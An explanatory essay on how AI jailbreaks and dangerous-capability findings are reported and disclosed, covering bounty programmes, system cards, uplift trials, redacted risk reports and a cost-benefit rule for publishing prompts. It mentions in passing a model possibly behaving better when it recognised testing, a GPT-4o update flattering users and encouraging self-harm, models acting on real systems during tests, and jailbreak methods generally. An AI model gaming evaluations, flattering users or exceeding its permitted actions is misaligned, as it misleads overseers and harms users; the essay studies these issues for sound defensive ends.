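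Longpre and other colleagues extended the idea in 2025 by calling for standard flaw reports and a shared way of sending them to every company affected. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues then built a tool for this in *FLARE-AI* (2026), after surveying 12 existing reporting systems and consulting 49 experts. Only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53, so a researcher whose jailbreak worked on several models had to describe it several times. The team found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Only two forms asked whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to, although the people who handle reports said they needed to know this to decide what was urgent.

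FLARE-AI has six compulsory questions and can send one report to many recipients. It doesn't store reports, since a central collection of unrepaired flaws would be an obvious target for thieves. Under its instructions, people should not submit child sexual abuse material as evidence, because possessing or sending it may be a crime. British terrorism researchers face a similar problem with manuals, but they have a research defence for possession. Security researchers tried early versions of the form on real flaws they had found, but nobody has yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or quicker repairs.

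Even a good reporting form only helps if developers accept reports. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude them from their vulnerability programmes. Google says such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request, and received only an automatic reply. A company may also have a legal reason not to respond, because a record that it knew about a flaw could later help someone sue it for negligence.

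OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but participants must first apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid them to discuss jailbreaks outside the programme without its consent, "even resolved ones", and OpenAI's terms cover every prompt, answer and finding. A company can reasonably ask for silence until it has repaired the flaw, but permanent silence is harder to defend, because outsiders can't find out whether the company made the repair or how long it took. The agreements also don't clearly allow a participant to warn a second company that has the same weakness. Classifying the American grid report had a similar effect on utilities.

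Anthropic has shown that a company can handle jailbreak reports with less secrecy. After the US government suspended access to its model Claude Fable 5 over an alleged cyber jailbreak, the company opened a separate channel for reporting such jailbreaks. Anyone can use it without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. But the channel doesn't pay for reports, and it covers only cyber jailbreaks of that one model. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic was also working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a standard way to measure how much harm a jailbreak could do, instead of only whether one was possible. A shared scale would make it harder for a company to play down a report, which is tempting when each company grades the flaws in its own product.

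Barton-Cooper and Gleave would narrow the confidentiality agreements to full prompts and harmful answers, and let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is repaired or a deadline passes. They also want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, warn every affected company at once and publish figures on how quickly each one responds. They base the idea on the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. Both men have an interest in the outcome, since Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. The proposal would still fix the main weakness of the present schemes, which let the company that made the mistake decide how serious it was and who else may hear about it. It would do much less for open-weight models, because a clearinghouse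 could not reach the copies people have downloaded.

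## How are findings of dangerous AI capabilities reported?

A dangerous capability finding describes what a model can do if nothing stops it. Unlike a jailbreak report, which gives the developer a specific input to block, it may contain no method. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra rates the model's hacking ability as "Critical". With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

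Nobody could break into a computer using that description, but a criminal could learn from it which model to seek, much as al-Zawahiri learned in 1999 from public warnings which weapons to read about. Defenders need the same information, because a hospital that knows such a model is coming can fix its security flaws sooner. OpenAI announced the finding before releasing the model, and planned to give the most advanced hacking functions first to testers and then to defenders.

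A developer can't simply repair a dangerous capability as it would a software flaw, because the same capability that helps a thief find a bank's weaknesses can help the bank find them too. The developer can restrict who uses the capability and train the model to refuse some requests, but a jailbreak may later bypass this training.

### What developers disclose

Developers publish many of these findings in system cards, documents that accompany a new model and describe how they tested it. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons in some detail, including two uplift trials, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, and automated tests. Anthropic uses two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones.

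*Section 2*, an online guide to the card, reproduces some of the scores. In a trial on virology protocols, average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent. People who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. On a separate biological modelling task, Mythos Preview did better than three-quarters of a group of leading American specialists but did not consistently match the top tenth. Readers learn much more from these comparisons than from a bare score, and they learn nothing about how to make a weapon. The chemical tests are weaker evidence because they relied on only two experts.

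By June the conclusions had become more worrying. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and said the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) instead compares Beam with Kimi K3, a rival open model. A small trial tested whether Beam gave more help than Kimi K3 to novices planning to reconstruct a dangerous virus. According to the report, the result was not statistically significant, and the trial covered only one virus. Comparing the two models is a reasonable way to test whether releasing Beam would make matters worse, but it doesn't show how dangerous either model is. If every developer compares its model with the latest rival, the help available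 to attackers could grow a little with each release without any trial showing a large increase.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) complains more broadly that companies use such different tasks, scoring rules and reporting practices that outsiders can't compare their results. Readers can't tell from these two trials whether Beam was more dangerous than Mythos Preview.

### The STREAM standard

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a common standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, covering the threat, how the test was built, how testers drew out the model's abilities, the model's results, the human or other baseline, and how the results are interpreted. A report gets one point for each criterion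 it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

Under one criterion, developers should explain what a score would show. In the standard's example, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert ability, and that a score of 60% or more would call for further tests. Registering this in advance makes it harder for a company to dismiss the test as unimportant after a bad result. Other criteria cover disagreements over the results and how long staff had to interpret them before release.

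STREAM also asks for a sample question and answer from each test. Developers may redact the dangerous parts if the sample still shows how hard the task is. In an example of good reporting, McCaslin and colleagues hide the pathogen's name and the steps of the procedure, but state how many steps are missing, roughly how many words they took up, and how difficult the question was compared with the rest of the test. Readers therefore know how much was removed, unlike readers of the deliberately blurred sentence in the Aum Shinrikyo study.

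Developers can leave out other sensitive details without losing points if they show those details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. McCaslin and colleagues recognise that test details can create information hazards and attention hazards. They argue that governments and outside experts need good evidence to avoid "both *excessive* and *insufficient* caution".

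The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could fully meet it by describing a poor test perfectly, although experts would then have enough information to see that the test was poor. The first version is also limited to benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks for the model, with only preliminary guidance on trials with people. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three reports from the spring of 2025, before it existed. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) state in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that no single report had met the criteria.

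### What the uplift trials found

By early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a researcher from a later trial, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. This raised the question of whether a beginner with such a model could do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. Its 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Over eight weeks, both groups worked without instruction on five tasks that together modelled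 producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). But the AI group got further on 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the team estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.62.

These results don't rule out that AI helped. The team had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. So few people finished that the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

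The results partly fit the view that written advice is a poor substitute for tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to handle equipment. However, the task that the researchers had expected to depend heavily on tacit skill, growing cells without contaminating them, was easier than expected, and more than half of the internet group managed it. On a harder task, assembling DNA, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. A better model could correct those factual errors without teaching anyone a manual skill.

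Comparison with a trial that needed no laboratory makes the gap between knowledge and practice clearer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The review suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and spot bad answers. If so, trials on novices underestimate how much AI would help a group with one trained member.

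The trial by Gupta and colleagues was much larger and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It was a joint project of Amazon and Nemesys Insights, a firm that also worked on the Beam trial. Gary Ackerman, who co-wrote the paper, has also written for the terrorism journal *Studies in Conflict & Terrorism*. The 527 participants, most of whom had a little relevant education, wrote attack plans for an imaginary adversary. Some used an AI model from the start, some had only the internet, and some first planned without the model and then used it to improve their plans. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI. Some of these experts were scientists, and others had studied terrorist tactics or had worked against terrorism or organised crime.

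Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans. Only the radiological plans met these criteria. The rule reduces the risk of false alarms, but a model could fail to meet it despite greatly helping people who start from nothing, if it does little for people who already have a plan. In at least one field, the effects on new and revised plans were both significant but in opposite directions.

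Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would have worked. The laboratory trial also suggests that a person can write a convincing plan without being able to follow it. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which few terrorists would have. Al-Qaeda, for example, struggled to get a dangerous strain. But a determined group could work for longer than the trial's eight weeks and use newer models than those in the trial, which date from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case.

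Both teams considered the risks of publication. Gupta and colleagues named the field in which the model helped most, which could attract attackers to that field. But Amazon had already retrained the model and updated its filters, and in repeat tests it no longer crossed the thresholds. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security reviewed the risks of publishing the laboratory trial and approved publication. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board, so it was not fully independent.

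The one measurable effect of publication was greater agreement about risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey in which people's estimates of the risk of a human-caused disease outbreak moved much closer together after they saw the laboratory results and one another's forecasts. Agreement doesn't make the forecasts right, and some people may have copied the others. Still, even this much evidence of a benefit is rare in the debate about openness.

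### Protein design and DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has asked for a dangerous sequence. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, working with the biochemist David Baker, used AI to write altered versions of the genetic code for a known toxin. They sent the sequences to four DNA companies, and the screening missed virtually all of them (The Tech, 2025). At a workshop that October, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council told the researchers they probably should not distribute their paper.

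Over the next two years, they worked with the companies and other specialists to develop and install updated screening software. They published the finding only after that, in *Science* in October 2025 (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*). A summary of the work, *The Paraphrase Project*, says that the updates greatly improved detection.

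The published paper reports that the weakness existed and that software can reduce it. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit, controls access to the sensitive data and considers who is asking and why. In the bird flu dispute, no agency would do this. The delay was unusually useful because a small number of companies could make the repair and were already involved. But it depended on those companies keeping quiet for two years, and a customer of a fifth company that had not updated its software would have had no warning.

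### AI persuasion

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, chose to be much more open about the persuasion research it did with the University of Oxford. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) analysed 18,978 online conversations with 6,923 people. Participants talked to an AI model or a human persuader, and the researchers measured how much their opinions on a British policy question changed. AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared in advance. In a separate test, AI raised donations to a charity by about 21 pence for every £1 people could give, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

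In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

Unlike OpenAI's statement about hacking, this study contains a method. It publishes the exact instructions given to the models and finds that persuasion depended largely on how many factual claims the model made, whether or not they were true. A propagandist could use that, but earlier work had already identified the same strategy. The finding is also useful to defenders. AI did no better than coached debaters when the researchers limited it to messages of human length, sent at human speed, and a website could impose a similar limit.

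Hackenburg and colleagues released their code and enough data to reproduce the results, but only 24 example conversations. The institute's policy forbids sharing the others because they often contain personal details, and because transcripts labelled with how much each person's opinion changed could help someone train a more persuasive model. Withholding them is sensible because thousands of scored conversations take a great deal of time and money to collect, unlike an instruction, which anyone can copy. As a result, other researchers can check the statistics, but for most conversations they cannot check whether the software counted the claims correctly.

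### The PHP leak

Security researchers using AI models to audit PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of websites, found two critical flaws that let an attacker take control of a server without a password. They reported the flaws privately to PHP's developers, but news of them spread in October 2026, before a fix was ready.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Shortly before 21 October | Attackers start trying to exploit the flaws |
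| 21 October | PHP releases emergency fixes, including for three older versions outside its normal support |
| 23 October | PHP warns of another flaw, which affects only unusual configurations |
| By 26 October | Attacks succeed against a researcher's decoy servers, with no reports of mass exploitation |
| Later | Security firms confirm attacks on real systems, and developers fix a third, related flaw |

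Website owners had no fix to install until 21 October. Some, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). PHP's developers considered an attack using the flaw announced on 23 October unlikely and did not rush out a fix. They advised owners to switch off one feature until the next routine update, according to The Hacker News' *PHP Warns of Another Unpatched RCE Risk* (2026).

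After the early calm, the security site OffSeq reported confirmed attacks, including break-ins to devices made by the security company Palo Alto Networks, and said that millions of servers remained vulnerable. It advises owners to install the fixes and search for signs of an earlier intrusion, since a fix does not remove an attacker who is already inside.

These accounts don't establish whether the first attackers used leaked details or only heard that serious flaws existed and went looking for them. The second possibility matters more than it used to. A rumour was of little use to most people when finding a flaw took a specialist weeks. But if an AI audit found the flaw, another person with a similar model may be able to find it again quickly after learning which software to examine.

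PHP's developers could not have copied the two-year delay in the protein case. Their fix had to reach the owners of millions of servers, and because PHP's code is public, anyone could see what had changed by comparing the old and new versions. Secrecy could protect those owners only for the short time before the release.

### Who can check a redacted claim?

When a developer removes part of a risk report, ordinary readers have to trust what remains. Anthropic removed text from its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, saying that some passages would have directly increased the risk of misuse and others would have revealed commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. The company let its technical staff read the full version and promised to show it to some outside reviewers, who would also comment on whether the cuts were appropriate.

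METR, one of those reviewers, read five passages that were missing from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In its review of the sabotage report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. However, it found several of the supporting arguments weak and worried that the model might have behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested. METR also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that a reviewer deciding before release doesn't have.

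METR was harsher about the part of Anthropic's next risk report that covered AI automating research and development. It did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion" that there was very little danger of catastrophe from this (METR (2026)). This is good evidence that an outside reviewer can publicly disagree with the company that gives it access. But the company still chooses whether to give access, and readers can't inspect the private evidence behind some of METR's judgements.

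Critics of this secrecy worry that it lets developers misreport danger in their own interest. A company preparing to launch a model has a reason to understate the danger. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests and the tobacco industry's misleading research, and note that a developer can make a model look safer by testing it only with its safeguards switched on. A company may also gain from overstating danger, because frightening capabilities can impress customers. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says the two have "the strongest overall cyber capabilities" of any model it has released. A regulator would read that as a warning, but it might also persuade a security company to buy access to the models.

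Anthropic argues that full disclosure would help attackers and that reviewers can judge the cuts. The first point is a good reason to hide a laboratory method, but not a commercial secret. The second depends on someone doing the review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the power to request an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*.

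Anthropic did disclose some of its own mistakes in that report. For eleven months, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on the platforms where outside contractors rated the model's answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges (The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anthropic said it had fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, according to a summary on Webull. Mowshowitz gave the company credit for its candour, on the assumption that "they are not silently omitting the worst of it" (Don't Worry About the Vase's *Anthropic Risk Report*), but outsiders can't test that assumption from the public version.

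A reviewer who sees every redacted passage in a company's report can still miss incidents the company has not noticed. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter about Anthropic models that had acted on real systems during tests that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. No report could have included the incident before Anthropic knew about it, so a reviewer would have needed the test records to find it.

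## Which norms from terrorism research transfer to AI misuse research?

A norm from terrorism research transfers to AI misuse research only if the reason for it still applies. The reasons for the five norms below still apply, at least in part, though some of the norms protect the public for less time or cover fewer kinds of material than they do in terrorism research.

| Norm in terrorism research | Why researchers follow it | Does the reason hold for AI? |
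|---|---|---|
| Describe patterns, not procedures | The steps are often what an attacker lacks | Yes for prompts and code, but readers can rebuild them sooner |
| Do not advertise how easy an attack is | Attackers have to choose among many methods | Yes for rankings of models or weapons, hardly at all for general warnings |
| Restrict raw material to approved readers | Scholars need originals that the public does not | Yes for prompts and transcripts, no for model weights already in circulation |
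| Consult officials but keep the decision | Officials know about defences but have their own reasons to prefer secrecy | Yes, and the same applies to developers |
| Store dangerous material safely | Storage limits the material's spread and shows that a copy is for research | Yes, and public text may also end up in training data |

### Patterns and procedures

The reason for leaving out the steps of an attack applies more strongly to jailbreaks than to most weapons. Anyone with a keyboard can use a working prompt they have copied, without the materials and practice that a weapons recipe requires. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "script kiddie" case, after the slang for an unskilled hacker who runs other people's programs.

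Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a publication mainly helps people in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability. The most skilled attackers could have found the result themselves, and the least skilled usually can't apply it. Finished code extends the zone to people with almost no skill. When a paper explains the idea but omits the code, beginners can't rebuild the code, though experts usually can.

AI tools weaken this protection, because a beginner can ask a model to write the missing code from the description. Jailbreak Foundry already does something similar with published papers. Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, which come from specific details such as a blueprint, from idea hazards, where a general idea is enough for someone with the right preparation to cause harm. As models get better at filling in details, more people will be able to act on a general idea.

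Some arguments also can't be made without quoting the exact words. *Blind Compliance* (2026) uses research on coercive control, in which one person dominates another, to analyse a jailbreak that gives the model a persona. The researchers reproduced the jailbreak because their argument depended on it. Its creator had publicly taken credit for it, and they reasoned that such prompts already circulate widely among jailbreakers but that few others have studied them. That is a fair reason to reprint a well-known prompt, much as a historian quotes a manifesto. The new explanation of why the prompt works is riskier, because it might help someone write better ones. The researchers considered this risk and judged that security researchers would gain more from the explanation.

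### Warnings that an attack is easy

Al-Zawahiri's 1999 message is the best evidence for not advertising how easy an attack is. Boyd (2011), in *Protecting Sensitive Information*, argues for voluntary restraint by scientists and journalists, and points out that uncertainty can deter people. He cites research on Lojack, a hidden transmitter that lets police track stolen cars. A thief who sees a steering-wheel lock moves on to the next car. But thieves can't see which cars have a transmitter, and car theft fell generally where owners used them.

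A public ranking of models by how easy they are to jailbreak lets an attacker go straight to the weakest. But a general statement that people can jailbreak chatbots reveals almost nothing, since anyone interested already knows it. The norm should therefore discourage authors from naming the weakest model or the most promising weapon before anyone can respond, but leave them free to give general warnings.

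Publicising a specific weakness can still get it fixed. The political scientists Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, say that the American power industry and DHS became serious about stockpiling spare parts for the grid only after many articles had described the shortage. Boyd gives a less encouraging example. In 2003 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported weaknesses in how the nuclear regulator issued licences. The regulator suspended the licensing programme only after the GAO found the same weaknesses four years later. Attackers could read the warning throughout that time, and some do read such reports. In 2010 an al-Qaeda affiliate cited a GAO assessment of cargo inspection in a document about its attempted attack.

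Boyd thinks ABC News handled a similar finding responsibly. In 2005, its reporters found poor security at nuclear research reactors on university campuses, and they told the universities and the government six weeks before the broadcast. AI researchers who rank models could likewise show each developer its result before publishing.

### Approved readers and consulted officials

Controlled access works only if the right people know what they can ask for. Shapiro and Siegel describe how the US Census Bureau posts its survey forms online, so that outside researchers can see the questions and propose a project without seeing any confidential answers. An AI team that withholds its prompts could publish a similar catalogue of their number, their languages and the kinds of harm they cover. Without one, only people who already know the team will know what it has. Shapiro and Siegel also warn that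 the controls limit analysts' independence. A researcher who depends on a company for access may hesitate to criticise it.

Journals consult officials because officials may know about defences that editors don't, as happened with the milk paper. Editors still make the final decision because officials have interests of their own. Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 American homeland security officials, and 40% said they gave "a lot" of weight to possible political backlash when deciding whether to share information. More than half thought a backlash very likely if they revealed a vulnerability and someone then attacked it. Officials are much less likely to get the blame when secrecy leaves a weakness unrepaired. The respondents had all attended one training centre and only 38% of those invited replied, so the exact percentages may not hold for officials in general.

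An AI developer often knows more about the defences than any official, but its motives are just as mixed. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarises an argument by the legal scholar Peter Swire that the owners of a system consider both security and competition when deciding what to reveal. A developer might ask a researcher to withhold a jailbreak because criminals would use it, or because customers would leave. The researcher should therefore consult the developer, and a government AI institute if the finding concerns weapons, but should set a deadline for replies and ask for reasons.

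The norm is harder to apply to preprints because they have no editor, so the author, who has an interest in publishing, makes the decision alone. Bostrom suggests bringing in less prejudiced outsiders when scholars decide whether to promote their own field. A colleague from outside the project could likewise help an author decide about a single paper.

### Storage and training data

AI misuse researchers also have to store dangerous material, including prompts, harmful answers and modified models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that once someone adapts an open-weight model for malicious use, others can pass it on. Researchers who remove a model's safeguards to test what it can do have created a very similar model, and should guard it at least as carefully as they would a terrorist manual.

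Terrorism scholars never had to consider training data. Developers train AI models on vast amounts of text, much of it from the internet, so a later model could learn a method from an open-access paper. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that models acquire most of their core knowledge in the initial stage of training, and that this knowledge is difficult to remove afterwards.

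Developers can filter dangerous text out of training data. Several studies found that this greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks, although one attempt on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss was ineffective. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes filtering as potentially more robust than safeguards that developers add later, which skilled users can often reverse.

This is another reason for researchers to keep a dangerous laboratory method behind a login, but nobody has measured how much one paper contributes. Casper and colleagues find that filtering seems to work best when it covers a whole scientific field, so a single author's restraint may achieve little if similar papers remain online. This reason is weaker for jailbreak prompts, because filtering does not seem to have a lasting effect on simpler tendencies, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests.

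### Repair, recall and cheap tests

The owner of a hosted model can act on a published finding. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and OpenAI could not recall.

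Keeping jailbreaks secret may achieve less for open-weight models than for other models, which weakens the case for guarding those jailbreaks most closely. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already modified thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and someone who can use one of those does not need a jailbreak. Secrecy matters more when a new open-weight model is far more capable than the modified ones. It also matters more when the model is very large, since *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that few people have the means to run and modify the largest models.

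Vague descriptions offer less protection because attackers can test claims about models with little effort. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises Swire's argument that secrecy helps most against a first attack and much less when attackers can probe a defence repeatedly. For example, a hacker can try a firewall many times, while soldiers who discover a minefield when storming a base can't easily try again.

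In an exchange on the Full Disclosure mailing list, Dave Aitel (2004), a computer security specialist, objected to one of Swire's examples because an attacker can run a program as often as necessary. Swire replied that this isn't true of a program on someone else's system. The same difference exists in AI, where a person with a downloaded model can try thousands of prompts in private, but someone who tries that many on a hosted model may lose their account. A hint about a new jailbreak is therefore most useful to someone with a downloaded copy.

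A user can usually find out within minutes that a prompt doesn't work. A weapons manual is harder to test, so an error in it can protect people for years.

### Advice that manuals could not give

Users can ask an AI model what went wrong, which they can't do with a manual. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes tests from August 2025 of biological troubleshooting and tacit knowledge. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models, and the best models came within five points of the estimated score for human experts.

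These scores measure only advice, and the laboratory trial with novices found no clear benefit from AI on the trial's main tasks. Even so, authors can no longer assume a method is safe to print because only a trained specialist could follow it. They need to check that assumption against current models, and a journal that accepted the assumption two years ago shouldn't treat that decision as a precedent.

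### A decision rule

Shapiro and Siegel argue that when private sharing is possible, the relevant question is whether full openness adds more benefit than risk. This comparison leads to a simple rule. A researcher should publish a detail if:

**added chance of a defence × loss the defence avoids > added chance of an attack × loss the attack causes**

Both chances are measured relative to what would happen if the researcher shared the detail privately. If the developer would repair a jailbreak after a private email, the repair doesn't count as a benefit of publication. Likewise, if attackers already have the prompt, their existing attacks don't count as harm caused by publication.

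The numbers in this table are invented.

| Detail | Expected benefit of publication | Expected harm of publication | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for a repaired jailbreak | 1% × $10 million = $100,000 | 0.2% × $10 million = $20,000 | Publish |
| Prompt that also works on open-weight models | 0.5% × $10 million = $50,000 | 2% × $10 million = $200,000 | Share privately |
| Aggregate capability score | 2% × $50 million = $1 million | 0.1% × $100 million = $100,000 | Publish |

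Publishing the repaired jailbreak helps developers whom the researcher didn't know to contact find the same flaw in their own models. The harm is small because the prompt no longer works on the original model. When the prompt also works on open-weight models, fewer defenders and more attackers can use it. The aggregate score contains no method, but it might lead a hospital to prepare for an attack or an attacker to attempt one.

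### When the numbers are uncertain

Each of these decisions changes if one estimate is wrong.

- Suppose the repair blocks only the exact wording, and a slightly different prompt still works. If the added chance of an attack is 3% instead of 0.2%, the expected harm is $300,000, and the researcher should not publish yet.
- Suppose equally capable open-weight models without safeguards are already easy to download. If publishing the prompt then adds only 0.1% to the chance of an attack, the expected harm is $10,000, less than the $50,000 benefit. The researcher should publish.
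- Suppose nobody with the power to prepare pays attention to the aggregate score. If the added chance of a defence is 0.1% instead of 2%, the benefit is $50,000, less than the $100,000 harm.

A researcher who is unsure should average over the possibilities instead of using only the most likely one. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the repair is sound, in which case publication adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of an attack, and a 10% chance that the repair is poor, in which case it adds 10 points. The average increase is 1.18 points, so the expected harm is $118,000. This exceeds the $100,000 benefit, even though the repair is probably sound.

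In that situation, the best decision may be to test the repair for a week. If it holds, the researcher can publish with more confidence. Waiting is valuable because the researcher can still publish later but can't withdraw a prompt once it is out. The wait should have a fixed end, though, or it may drag on like the delay that kept the grid report from utilities for years.

The arithmetic is least useful for catastrophes. If an attack would cost $1 trillion, an added chance of one in ten million produces an expected harm of $100,000, which cancels the benefit in the first example. Nobody can reliably distinguish one in ten million from one in a billion, so the answer would depend on a guess. For such material, a better test is whether the researcher can name a defender who needs the detail and can't get it privately. If the researcher can't name one, there is little reason to take even a very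 small risk.

### How the rule compares with theories of disclosure

Most of the factors Shevlane and Dafoe list fit into the rule. Publication increases the chance of an attack less if attackers would discover the result anyway or couldn't apply it, and it increases the chance of a defence more if a solution exists and is easy to spread.

Shevlane and Dafoe disagree with a common use of such reasoning, however. Suppose ten teams are about to publish the same jailbreak. Each can say that its own paper adds almost nothing to the risk, so all ten publish. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude that argument and have researchers ask what they would want every team in the field to decide. Without this correction, the rule would permit almost any paper in a crowded area. This matters for AI because many of the hacking agents that Happe and Cito audited build on the same few ideas.

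Computer specialists say there is "no security through obscurity", and soldiers say that "loose lips sink ships". Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, argued that these contradictory clichés are each right in different conditions, depending on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

| | Helps defenders a little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
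| **Helps attackers a little** | Public domain: disclosure changes little | Open source: disclose |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep secret | Information sharing: depends on the case |

The repaired jailbreak belongs with open source, and the prompt that works on open-weight models is closer to the military case. An unrepaired jailbreak that works on several companies' models belongs under information sharing. The grid alone doesn't give an answer in this last case, which also depends on the sizes of the two effects and of the possible losses.

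Swire's theory also complicates the advice about open-weight models. According to Cybersecurity Wiki, he concluded that disclosure helps defenders more when there are many separate users, no way to reach only the friendly ones, and no authority that can impose a fix. Open-weight models meet all three conditions, which suggests publishing more about them.

The two kinds of advice are compatible because they concern different defenders. A hospital that runs a chatbot on an open-weight model can add a filter to stop outsiders from jailbreaking it, but it needs to know what to filter. The filter won't stop a criminal who runs a separate copy of the model. A researcher can help the hospital by publishing the category of attack and a tested filter, without giving the criminal the finished prompt. The researcher still needs to check the filter before releasing it, since a detailed one might reveal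 the prompt it blocks.

Shapiro and Siegel favour openness about general information when defenders can find and repair weaknesses faster than terrorists can find and exploit them. They expected defenders to be faster because governments can draw on far more analysts than a small underground group. AI could narrow that advantage by giving a small group some of the analysis it lacks, but it also gives defenders more, so the result depends on which side acts on what it learns. In the PHP case, attackers began before website owners had a fix to install.

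Shapiro and Siegel's analysis also shows that protecting one target can shift an attack to another. If a developer blocks a jailbreak and the attacker switches to an open-weight model, the fix prevents less harm than it seems to. The rule should count only the harm that the fix still prevents after attackers switch.

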